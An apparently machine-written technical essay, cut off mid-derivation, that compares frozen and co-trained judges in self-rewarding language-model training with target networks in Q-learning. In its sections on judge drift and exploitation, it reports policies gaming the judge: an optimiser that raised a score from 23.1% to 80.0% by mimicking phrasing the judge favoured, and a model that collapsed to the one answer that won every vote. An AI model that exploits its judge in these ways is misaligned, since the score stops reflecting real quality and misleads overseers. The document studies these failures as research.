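# Frozen Reference Judges in Self-Rewarding Alignment and the Lessons of Target Networks

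## The self-rewarding loop and the choice of judge

In self-rewarding training, a language model learns from preference data that it produces itself. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge derived from the same model ranks them, and a training step makes the higher-ranked answers more likely and the lower-ranked ones less likely. The cycle then repeats without new human labels. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

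In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the language model changes. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) describes this as a bottleneck, because a fixed reward model cannot improve during training and is only as good as the human data behind it. The paper instead lets the judge change along with the model. Anyone building such a system can use as the judge a snapshot of the model kept for the whole run, a copy that trails some way behind, or the latest version of the model. Does using a fixed snapshot make training on self-generated preferences stable, or does it only delay the training's failure?

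Recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether to freeze the judge. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) took its labels from majority votes among the current model's own answers, so the judge changed with every update. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, accuracy on held-out tests rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. This result seems to favour freezing. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) compared a frozen judge with one that trained alongside the model, and the frozen version kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off. *J-Zero* stopped each run once its average score began to fall, so it is not known whether a collapse would have followed.

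In this report, the *policy* is the language model that training is meant to improve. The *judge* is the model, or the scoring rule computed from a model, that ranks the policy's answers during training.

### One round of the loop

Yuan and colleagues began by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on two small datasets from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. One dataset held 3,200 prompts with good answers. The other held 1,630 examples of judging, each with a written justification and a score out of five. An earlier fine-tuned model wrote these judgments, and the researchers kept the ones whose scores agreed with the human rankings. The resulting model, M1, could both answer prompts and judge answers.

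Each round starts with a new prompt, written by a separate model that never changes, Llama 2-Chat 70B, in imitation of eight sample prompts. M1 answers the prompt four times, with enough sampling randomness for the answers to differ. M1 then judges each answer using a fixed judging prompt, with instructions to add one point for each of five criteria: the answer is relevant, covers a substantial part of the question, deals usefully with the basics, is clear and well organised, and shows expert knowledge without padding. Because scores vary from one sample to the next, M1 judges each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.

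Suppose the four average scores are 4.33, 4, 3.67 and 2.33. The procedure takes the top answer as preferred and the bottom answer as rejected, and discards the middle two. If the highest and lowest scores are equal, it drops the pair. M1 produced 3,964 pairs this way, and training on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO) gave M2. M2 then wrote and judged its own answers, yielding 6,942 pairs, and another DPO run on those pairs gave M3.

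Training uses only the order of the two answers' scores. Scores of 5 and 1 give the same kind of example as scores of 4.33 and 4, so inflating every score by the same amount does no harm, but swapping the best and worst answers trains the policy to prefer the worst one. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the trouble in self-rewarding training to this step, because the judge has to pick a winner even when people would rate the two answers equally good, and training then treats an arbitrary choice as a real preference.

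The loop was not quite closed, because Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2, an outside model from Anthropic, to decide when to stop each DPO run. Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints on 253 validation examples, so it helped select the policy that went into the next round, even though it labelled none of the training pairs.

This cycle of sampling, pairing and training is called iterative DPO. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They also sampled four answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst, but their judge was a fixed external reward model. Yuan and colleagues kept the cycle but used the policy itself as the judge, and reported that it improved at both answering and judging over the rounds.

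### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that RLHF already used. It rewards the policy for high-scoring answers and charges it for moving away from a fixed starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, the model that the objective penalises $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and the KL coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

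This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_r$ is that best policy and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, and when both answers share a prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only pairs of answers and two language models:

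$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The log-ratio $h(y)$ compares an answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference policy. The loss falls when the policy raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference policy, by a larger factor than it raises the rejected answer's.

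A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began, because each pair's effect on the policy fades sooner. The update from each pair includes a weight of $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$, where the margin is the difference between the two log-ratios. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, the margin is 0 and the weight is one half. Once the margin reaches 10, the weight has dropped to 0.27 with β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, and to less than 0.01 with β = 0.5.

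The formula has no term for the judge. The judge acts on the policy only by deciding which answer gets the subscript $w$.

### The reference policy and the judge

The two are easy to confuse because "reference model" can mean either the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss or a snapshot that labels the pairs. Sometimes one network does both jobs. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model both to answer prompts and to pick the better of two answers. They then made two copies of it. One became the policy, while the other stayed frozen, supplied the denominators in the DPO loss and judged every new pair. One attraction of their method, SELF-JUDGE, was that it holds two models in memory, while RLHF holds three.

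Other arrangements of the judge and reference policy are possible. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) used preference labels collected before training as its judge and updated the reference policy, either by blending a fraction of the policy's weights into it at every step or by copying the policy over it at fixed intervals. Shafayat and colleagues instead took votes from the current policy and used a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, to keep that policy close to the fixed base model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical treatment, updates both the judge and the reference policy. It scores each answer by its log-probability under the current model, which is also the reference policy.

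| | Judge frozen | Judge refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference policy frozen** | One snapshot does both jobs (Lee and colleagues) | Current model votes, base model anchors (Shafayat and colleagues) |
| **Reference policy refreshed** | Labels fixed, anchor moves (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | Current model does both jobs (*Why Self-Rewarding Works*) |

Yuan and colleagues' method belongs in the right-hand column, but its row is unclear from the main text, which doesn't specify the reference policy.

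The row matters because the choice of reference policy interacts with the choice of judge. One reason Rafailov and colleagues give for the penalty is that it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. If the reference policy is updated every round, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. *RSPO* (2025) warns that when self-play methods use a fixed preference model for many rounds, the policy can end up far from its starting point, producing answers that a small preference model (0.4 billion parameters in the paper's example) may misjudge. But *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that a fixed reference policy can cap performance, because the loss penalizes every departure from a model that training is supposed to improve on. Gorbatovski and colleagues got better results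 by updating the reference policy. An experiment that freezes or updates the judge and the reference policy together therefore cannot show which of the two made the difference.

Some methods build the judge from both the live model and the frozen reference policy. Models of around 7 billion parameters judge badly when prompted for a score, so Wang and colleagues scored answers by $\log \pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. For a given answer, only the first term changes during training, because the second comes from the frozen reference policy.

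### Frozen, slowly updated and co-trained judges

Write $\phi_t$ for the judge's weights after update $t$ and $\theta_t$ for the policy's. When the judge is a copy of the policy, one rule covers the choices:

$$\phi_{t}=(1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1}+\alpha\,\theta_{t}$$

With α = 0, the judge is a *frozen judge* that stays at its first snapshot; with α = 1, it is a *co-trained judge* that always matches the latest policy. Values in between give a *slowly updated judge*, here a moving average of past policies. At α = 0.01, an old snapshot's share of the average halves about every 69 updates. Copying the policy into the judge at intervals and keeping the judge fixed in between produces a similar lag. *Co-rewarding* (2025) pairs a fast-moving student with a slowly updated teacher and treats the teacher's answers as correct when training the student.

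Co-trained judges differ greatly in how often their labels are refreshed. Shafayat and colleagues drew new votes for every update. In the loop of Yuan and colleagues, M1 labelled all its pairs before DPO began, and at their batch size of 16, one pass over those pairs takes about 248 updates, during which the labels don't change. Their judge still counts as co-trained because in each round the same model writes and judges the answers. But if we count updates rather than rounds, we could fairly call it frozen for a few hundred steps at a time.

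A co-trained judge can be a separate model from the policy. *J-Zero* trains a reward model for eight steps in each round on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced, so the model never learns from its own scores. *EvoLM* (2026) is harder to classify. Its judge's weights stay fixed, but the judge scores answers against written criteria, and the model that writes the criteria trains jointly with the policy. The same answer can therefore get a different score later in training. In terms of stability, this looks closer to a co-trained judge, because the policy learns from scores that can change.

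### Judge drift and exploitation

*Judge drift* is a change in the judge's own verdicts that takes them further from true quality. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports an example in which one model wrote answers, judged them, and also judged its own judgments to get better at judging. When successive versions of the judge scored answers from the same original model, the mean score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to over 4.7 after two rounds. The drift was mild, because DPO uses only the order of the scores, and the judge's agreement with GPT-4 about which answer was better went up in the same period. But the scores crowded near the top of the scale, which left the judge less able to tell good answers apart.

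*Exploitation* occurs when the policy moves towards answers that the judge scores too highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that repeatedly revised an AI agent to raise its score from a judge. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely because the agent's output came to mimic phrasing that the judge rewarded. Nobody had directed the optimiser to this weakness. Mimicking the phrasing was an easier way to raise the score than doing the task more precisely, and it would work just as well on a frozen judge.

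Freezing the judge prevents its scoring from drifting. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes to measure a related kind of drift as one minus the correlation between a judge's current and initial scores, which is always zero for a frozen judge scoring the same answers. But this formula measures change, not error, so it would count an improving judge as drifting and still give zero drift for a frozen judge that was wrong from the start. *PromptOps* (2026), which deals with judges for deployed chatbots, instead uses "judge drift" to describe a fixed judge that agrees less with people because the incoming cases have changed. In a training loop, the policy itself changes the cases, and the resulting loss of agreement allows the policy to exploit the judge.

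With a co-trained judge, the two failures can merge. Shafayat and colleagues observed a collapse after which the model produced near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Training had changed the voters along with the policy, which had learned to give the answer that won every vote.

### Why target networks come to mind

A similar choice arose earlier in deep reinforcement learning. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. The values it trains towards come from a target network, which is a delayed copy of the network being trained. In self-rewarding training, the policy likewise trains on labels computed from a copy of itself, and if the copy has no delay, every update to the policy also changes its training target. The judge is the counterpart of the target network because it produces the training signal,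 while the reference policy only limits how far the policy moves in response. The reference policy can be mistaken for the counterpart because Gorbatovski and colleagues update it with the blending and copying rules that reinforcement learning uses for target networks. They liken their method to trust-region optimisation, which limits the size of each step.

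## How target networks stabilise Q-learning

In Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward that will follow from that choice if the agent chooses well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

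After each step, Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards a target:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Only $r$ in the target comes from the environment. The rest is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from $s'$. This estimate tends to be too high because it is the maximum of several noisy estimates, an error called overestimation bias. Training an estimate towards a target that contains an estimate is called *bootstrapping*. It spreads information about a reward backwards, step by step, to the choices that led to it, so the agent can learn from a game before it ends.

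On a small problem, the agent can keep a table with a separate entry for every state and action, but an Atari game has far too many possible screens for that. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind built to play Atari games from the screen image, replaces the table with a neural network, so what the agent learns about one screen carries over to similar ones. This also causes a problem, because successive screens look almost alike. A change of weights that raises $Q(s,a)$ usually raises the values at $s'$ as well, so the target goes up just after the estimate has moved towards it.

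### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, gave the name *deadly triad* to three ingredients that together can make value estimates grow without limit: bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning. Function approximation means computing values from weights that many states share. Off-policy learning means learning the value of one way of acting from data produced by another.

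Removing any one of the three takes away a step by which errors grow. Without bootstrapping, the targets are rewards the agent received, so errors in its estimates can't enter them. With a table, changing one entry doesn't affect the others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains that when the data come from the policy being evaluated, the agent updates each state about as often as it uses that state's value in a target. It therefore soon corrects errors that spread to a state from updates to others. However, the proof that such data prevent divergence covers only linear approximators, where a value is a weighted sum of fixed features. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) points to known cases in which nonlinear approximators diverge even on such data.

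DQN combines all three ingredients. Its targets assume that the agent will take the action it rates highest, but the agent sometimes acts at random to explore. It also trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of steps taken by earlier versions of the agent. Although this combination could in theory make it fail badly, DQN learned to play many Atari games, partly because of its target network.

### Hard and soft copies

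If $w$ stands for the weights in training and $w^-$ for the older weights in the target network, the target becomes:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';w^-)$$

Each training step changes $w$ but not $w^-$, so an update can no longer shift its own target. Between refreshes, the problem is ordinary regression on fixed targets, which gradient descent handles well.

There are two common ways to refresh the copy. A *hard update* copies $w$ into $w^-$ every $K$ steps. A *soft update* blends a small fraction τ of the current weights into the copy each time, using the moving-average rule for a slowly updated judge with τ in place of α. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) sets τ to 0.005 in TD3, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. At that rate, the share of any earlier set of weights in the copy halves about every 138 updates.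 Setting τ = 1 or $K$ = 1 removes the delay and leaves Q-learning without a target network.

### An example with a single weight

Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate the triad with a small example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. A single weight $w$ determines the estimated values of its two states, which are $w$ for the first and $2w$ for the second. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so the correct weight is $w = 0$.

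Suppose training updates only the first state, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. Without a target network, each update gives:

$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\,(0.9\times 2w-w)=1.08\,w$$

After 100 updates, $w$ is about 2,200 times its starting value. Raising $w$ by 1 raises the estimate by 1 and the target by 1.8, so each update widens the gap between them instead of narrowing it.

A target network holds the second state's value at $2w^-$, and the update becomes:

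$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\,(1.8\,w^--w)$$

Now $w$ approaches $1.8w^-$ and stops there. If $w$ and $w^-$ both start at 1 and the copy refreshes every 100 steps, $w$ is almost exactly 1.8 at the first refresh, 3.24 at the second and 5.83 at the third. It keeps growing, but takes about 1,300 steps to reach the size it reached in 100 steps without the copy.

| Steps between refreshes | Growth per refresh | Growth after 100 steps | Growth after 1,000 steps |
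|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no delay) | 1.08-fold | 2,200-fold | 3 × 10³³-fold |
| 10 | 1.52-fold | 66-fold | 2 × 10¹⁸-fold |
| 100 | 1.80-fold | 1.8-fold | 357-fold |
| Never refreshed | – | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold |

Here $w$ diverges whatever the interval between refreshes, because every refresh multiplies it by more than one. Van Hasselt and colleagues also note, in general terms, that a target network slows the divergence in this example by the copying period but does not prevent it. Never refreshing the copy keeps $w$ bounded, at 1.8 times its starting value, but $w$ stays wrong however long training runs.

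Data from the second state would fix the example. If the agent updated the second state as often as it really visits it, those updates would lower $w$ faster than updates at the first state raise it. Updating the two states equally often is not enough when γ is large.

### Two loops and one inequality

*The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) treats learning with hard updates as two nested loops. The inner loop runs for $K$ steps and fits the Q-values to targets from a fixed target network. The outer loop refreshes that network.

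If the inner loop fitted its targets perfectly, each turn of the outer loop would carry out one exact *Bellman update*. This replaces every Q-value with the expected value of $r+\gamma\max Q(s',a')$, computed from the old Q-values. An exact Bellman update is a contraction: it multiplies the largest error in the table by γ or less. A real inner loop works from random samples and stops after $K$ steps, so it misses the exact update by some amount. The two effects add up to:

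$$E_{n+1}\le\gamma E_n+\eta_n$$

$E_n$ is the largest error in any entry of the table at the start of outer loop $n$, measured against the optimal Q-values. The left-hand side is the expected error one refresh later. $\eta_n$ is the inner loop's expected error, measured as the largest difference between the table it produced and the one an exact Bellman update would have produced.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the inner loop always misses by 0.5. One refresh reduces an error of 100 to at most 90.5, only slightly more than the 90 that a perfect inner loop would give. But once the error is down to 5, the contraction removes 0.5 and the inner loop may add 0.5 back, so the guarantee stops improving. This floor is $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which here is ten times the inner loop's miss.

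A longer interval lowers the floor, though at a price. Weissmann and colleagues show that the bound on $\eta_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the miss takes four times as many steps between refreshes. Early in learning those extra steps are mostly wasted, because even a rough inner loop moves the table in the right direction. Late in learning they are necessary. The best schedule therefore begins with short intervals and lengthens them geometrically. (The paper's term for $K$ is "target update frequency", although $K$ counts the steps between copies, so an increasing frequency in its sense means less frequent copying.)

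In the main theorem, the interval between target refreshes grows at a rate of order $\gamma^{-2n/3}$, where n is the number of refreshes. At γ = 0.9, each interval is about 7% longer than the one before, so the length doubles roughly every ten refreshes. The detailed version of the theorem uses a more conservative contraction factor, $(1+\gamma)/2$, which reduces the growth to about 3.5% per refresh. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, a modest improvement on $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ for the best constant interval.

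The difference looked larger in Weissmann and colleagues' experiments. On a small grid world, over 50 random seeds, they compared constant intervals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps with the lengthening schedule. With short constant intervals, the error fell fast and then levelled off while still substantial. With long ones, it kept falling, but slowly. With the lengthening schedule, it fell about as fast at first as with the short intervals and did not level off. They saw a similar pattern when they trained a DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Training sometimes failed outright with short intervals, progressed quickly and then stalled with medium ones, and succeeded slowly with long ones. To stay close to the theory, they trained that network with plain gradient descent instead of the more usual Adam optimiser.

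Their proofs apply to tables and assume that the agent tries every action in every state with at least some minimum probability at each step. The one-weight example violates both conditions. An exact Bellman update would set both of its state values to $1.8w$, reducing the largest error from $2w$ to $1.8w$, by the promised factor of 0.9. But the network has only one weight, so fitting the first state to $1.8w$ sets the second to $3.6w$, twice its Bellman target. The surplus of $1.8w$ is part of $\eta_n$. Lengthening the interval by increasing $K$ does not reduce this surplus, because it corrects only the error that more fitting would remove, and the surplus comes from the shared weight.

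### What happens in deep networks

In the original DQN experiments, agents trained on each of five Atari games for 10 million frames, with and without the target network and with and without the replay buffer. Removing only the target network lowered the best score on Breakout from about 317 to 241, and on Seaquest from about 2,894 to 823. Removing only the replay buffer lowered the Breakout score to 10. The target network helped on every game, but DQN could still learn without it, and removing the replay buffer lowered scores more on four of the five games.

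That test measured scores, which do not show whether the value estimates diverged. Van Hasselt and colleagues examined the values directly in a much larger study of 57 Atari games. They varied the form of the target, the number of real rewards it included before bootstrapping, the size of the network and the way the agent sampled its replay buffer. This gave 336 settings per game, each run three times for about 20 million frames. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They counted a run as *soft divergence* if any estimate exceeded this limit.

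Comparing four forms of the target separated the effect of the delayed copy from the effect of correcting overestimation. Ordinary Q-learning, which uses neither, soft-diverged in 61% of runs. "Inverse double Q-learning", which uses the delayed copy only to choose the next action and the live network to value it, soft-diverged in 33%. This variant reduces overestimation but still bootstraps from the live network. The two variants that took their values from the delayed copy were the most stable, and the one that also corrected overestimation, double Q-learning, soft-diverged in about 10% of runs at every network size. Delay and correction each helped, and the benefit of the delay did not come only from reducing overestimation.

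No run in the study diverged without bound, though estimates often rose above a million before falling back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this in the two-state example by adding a second learnable parameter, which made the values first seem to diverge and then converge on zero. So extra parameters can sometimes let a network recover when a network with a single shared weight would keep diverging. Agents with unrealistic values still tended to play worse. Some with values of around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because the inflated estimates kept the actions in roughly the right order.

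The delay did not make the triad harmless either. When the agent sampled its replay buffer more unevenly, favouring the steps with the largest errors, the data moved further from what the current policy would produce. The soft-divergence rate of double Q-learning then rose from 2% to 23%, even with the target network.

Fujimoto and colleagues ran a smaller test that helps explain the source of the instability. TD3 is an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. They tracked the critic's average value estimate on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with no target network (τ = 1) and with soft updates at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01. They did this both with a fixed policy and with one that kept learning from the critic.

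With the fixed policy, all settings reached similar values, and removing the target network made the estimates more volatile but did no lasting harm. With the learning policy, the estimates diverged sharply when the target followed the critic quickly. Both cases used bootstrapping, so bootstrapping alone cannot explain the difference. A learning policy shifts towards actions the critic overrates, the inflated ratings enter the next targets, and the critic's errors then make the policy even worse. With a slow target, the critic can correct its estimates before they enter the targets. The test covers a single environment, but it is the most relevant test for self-rewarding training, where the policy also learns from the model that scores it.

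If feedback between the policy and the critic causes the problem, updating the policy less often should also help. TD3 updates the policy and the target networks once for every two critic updates. Removing this delay from the full algorithm reduced the average return from 3,305 to 2,407 on Hopper and from 4,185 to 3,754 on Ant, a four-legged robot, but raised it slightly on two other robots. These results are weaker support than the divergence test would suggest, although the runs still used slowly updated target networks, which may already have removed most of the problem.

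The best interval also depends on the learning rule, so an interval that works for one method is poor evidence about what will work for another. In *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019) tested five rules with a DQN-like network on mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Changing the update interval had less effect on Q-learning and on Sarsa, which bootstraps from the action the agent took, than on the other three rules.

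In standard DQN, the delayed copy supplies targets but does not limit how far the live network moves away from it. *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network* (Asadi, Fakoor and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty on the distance between the two sets of weights, so that the copy also restrained the live network, much as one snapshot can serve as both judge and reference policy. On 55 Atari games with five random seeds each, the penalty clearly improved both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger agent built on DQN.

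The same authors used a planning problem on an 8 × 8 grid to test when the anchor helps. They added random errors of known size to the value updates and varied how strongly the anchor held each new estimate near the old one. A moderate strength gave the best policies, and the best strength increased with the size of the errors. According to their analysis, the anchor should be dropped when there are no errors, because it then only slows learning. This matches the inequality of Weissmann and colleagues.

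### When convergence is proved

The theory of Weissmann and colleagues covers the maximum in the Q-learning target but not neural networks. The proof by Fellows and colleagues, which deals with hard updates, allows nonlinear networks and off-policy data. It covers only the estimation of one fixed policy's value, however, so the target contains no maximum and the estimates are never used to improve the policy.

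They analyse only what happens to the target network's weights. One refresh is a single large step for $w^-$, made up of $K$ small training steps. As $K$ grows, the large step comes closer to a *fully fitted* step, in which the inner loop runs to completion. Their bound on how much one refresh can multiply the distance to the solution has the form:

$$C(K)=\rho^{K-1}J_{\text{TD}}+\big(1+\rho^{K-1}\big)J_{\text{fit}}$$

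$J_{\text{TD}}$ is the largest factor by which one ordinary update, without any delay, can multiply the distance. $J_{\text{fit}}$ is the corresponding factor for a fully fitted step. The closer ρ is to 1, the more slowly the inner loop converges. If $C(K)$ is below 1, the expected distance shrinks at each refresh, apart from random noise.

As $K$ grows, the powers of ρ shrink towards zero and $C(K)$ approaches $J_{\text{fit}}$. A long enough interval can therefore stabilise learning that would otherwise diverge, provided the fully fitted procedure is stable. In one of the paper's illustrations, where $J_{\text{TD}}$ is 1.5 and $J_{\text{fit}}$ is 0.85, the shortest interval that brings the bound below 1 is 28 steps with ρ = 0.9 and 275 steps with ρ = 0.99.

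The guarantee also requires the inner loop's loss to curve upwards in every direction throughout a region that the weights never leave, and the step size to be small enough for that curvature. Even then, with a constant step size, the weights keep fluctuating in a neighbourhood of the solution. A smaller step size makes this neighbourhood smaller. But if the step size shrinks to zero, $K$ steps barely move the weights, so the old and new copies are nearly the same. Learning with a target network then converges only where learning without one would.

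Fellows and colleagues tested the result on Baird's counterexample, a small problem with zero rewards on which ordinary off-policy learning diverges. The training data cover all the states evenly, while the policy under evaluation moves to one state and stays there. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the error diverged without a delay between target updates. It diverged more slowly with updates every 5 or 10 steps, and converged at intervals of 500 steps and above.

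A long delay thus stabilised learning on Baird's problem, but no delay does so in the one-weight example. A fully fitted step there turns $w$ into $1.8w$, so $J_{\text{fit}}$ is 1.8 and every increase in $K$ brings the procedure closer to one that diverges. A target network makes learning behave more like its fully fitted version, so a long delay can stabilise learning only if that version converges.

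Fellows and colleagues propose a way round this. They add a regularisation term that ties the live weights to the copied ones, and they argue that suitable settings of it always make the fully fitted procedure stable, whatever the problem. The one-weight example seems to contradict them. Their term is designed to leave the ordinary, undelayed update unchanged, and here that forces the inner step into the form:

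$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\,\big[(h+0.8)\,w^--h\,w\big]$$

where $h$ depends on the settings. For the inner loop to converge, $h$ has to be positive, and $w$ then settles at $(1+0.8/h)\,w^-$, which is further from zero than $w^-$ was. Stronger regularisation makes each refresh do less damage, so it slows the divergence further. It cannot reverse it. Their convergence theorem still holds where its conditions are met, but "whatever the problem" is too strong.

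An earlier proof by Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) also covers off-policy learning with a target network. According to Fellows and colleagues, it applies to linear approximators and requires a projection, which forces both sets of weights back into a fixed region whenever they leave it. It also uses a regularisation term that changes the solution, so learning can converge to a different answer from the original method's.

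None of these results covers DQN as people use it, with a deep network, a maximum in the target and a policy that changes with the values. The experiment of Fujimoto and colleagues suggests that the changing policy is the most important omission, since learning was stable without any delay when the policy stayed fixed.

### Doing without a target network

If a target network works mainly by keeping errors from feeding back too quickly, other ways of weakening the feedback should work too. One is to use a *multi-step return*, which adds up the actual rewards from $n$ steps before it bootstraps from an estimate, so the estimate has a weight of $\gamma^n$ in the target instead of $\gamma$. In the one-weight example, a ten-step return gives the first state a target of $0.9^{10}\times 2w$, or about $0.70w$. This is smaller than the current estimate of $w$, so $w$ shrinks towards zero without a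 delayed copy. Seven steps are enough to stop the divergence, which a target network could only slow.

The Atari study of van Hasselt and colleagues shows the same effect in deep networks. Q-learning without a target network soft-diverged in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, and in 21% when it bootstrapped after ten. The highest-scoring combination of settings used ten-step returns, a large network and plain Q-learning with no target network. The runs lasted only 20 million frames, so this result might not hold for longer training, but it does show that the most stable target need not perform best.

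Another approach is to add normalisation to the network. CrossQ, a method for robot control, removes the target networks from an actor-critic algorithm and adds batch normalisation to the critic. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using their average and spread over a batch of examples. Each batch combines current and next state-action pairs, so the estimate and its target go through the same rescaling. PQN, a simplified form of deep Q-learning, removes both the target network and the replay buffer. It relies on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals separately for each example, and on fresh data from many parallel copies of the environment.

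Both methods learn competitively without a delayed copy, which counts against the view that deep Q-learning needs one. They are less informative about the effect of removing only the target network from an existing system. The DQN ablation and the 61% soft-divergence rate show that the delay clearly helped in that case. PQN also weakens a second ingredient of the triad, because fresh experience from parallel environments is much closer to on-policy than an old replay buffer is. In both methods, as in DQN, the reward in every target still comes from the environment.

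## The case for keeping the judge frozen

Self-rewarding training gets its whole reward signal from the judge rather than from an environment, so any link between training and the real quality of answers has to be in the judge at the start. Updates to the policy never reach a frozen judge's weights, so freezing preserves that link and prevents the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, in which training changed the voters.

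Freezing the judge also keeps the objective fixed. An answer that scores 0.8 in the first round scores 0.8 in the tenth, apart from sampling noise. Because the judge is never updated, errors cannot pass from the policy into the judge and back. Training becomes ordinary optimisation of one function, as in Q-learning between updates to the target network.

Freezing the judge makes scores from different rounds comparable. If the average score rises under a frozen judge, the answers must have changed, whereas the rising scores in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* came from a more generous judge. Developers can also audit a frozen judge just once. They can measure its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, on a set of test answers, and the result will hold for those answers until training ends. With a changing judge, they would have to repeat the audit after every update.

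In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues froze the judge to keep the reward stable. Their judge was the base model the policy started from, so this is the closest experiment to the method in question. Most other evidence on frozen judges comes from judges that were never copies of the policy, such as reward models or larger language models. This evidence can show how a policy behaves when its judge does not change, but a snapshot of the policy may have different weaknesses from those judges.

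### How pressure on the judge builds up

A frozen judge still makes mistakes, and the damage they do depends on how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores. Let $J(x,y)$ be the frozen judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If each round solves the KL-regularised objective exactly, the first round gives:

$$\pi_1(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(J(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the reference policy stays at $\pi_0$, the second round has the same judge, reference policy and β as the first, so it has the same solution. After any number of rounds, the policy is still proportional to $\pi_0\exp(J/\beta)$.

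Now suppose each round takes the latest policy as its reference. The second round multiplies $\pi_1$ by $\exp(J/\beta)$, but $\pi_1$ already contains that factor. After $T$ rounds:

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(T\,J(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

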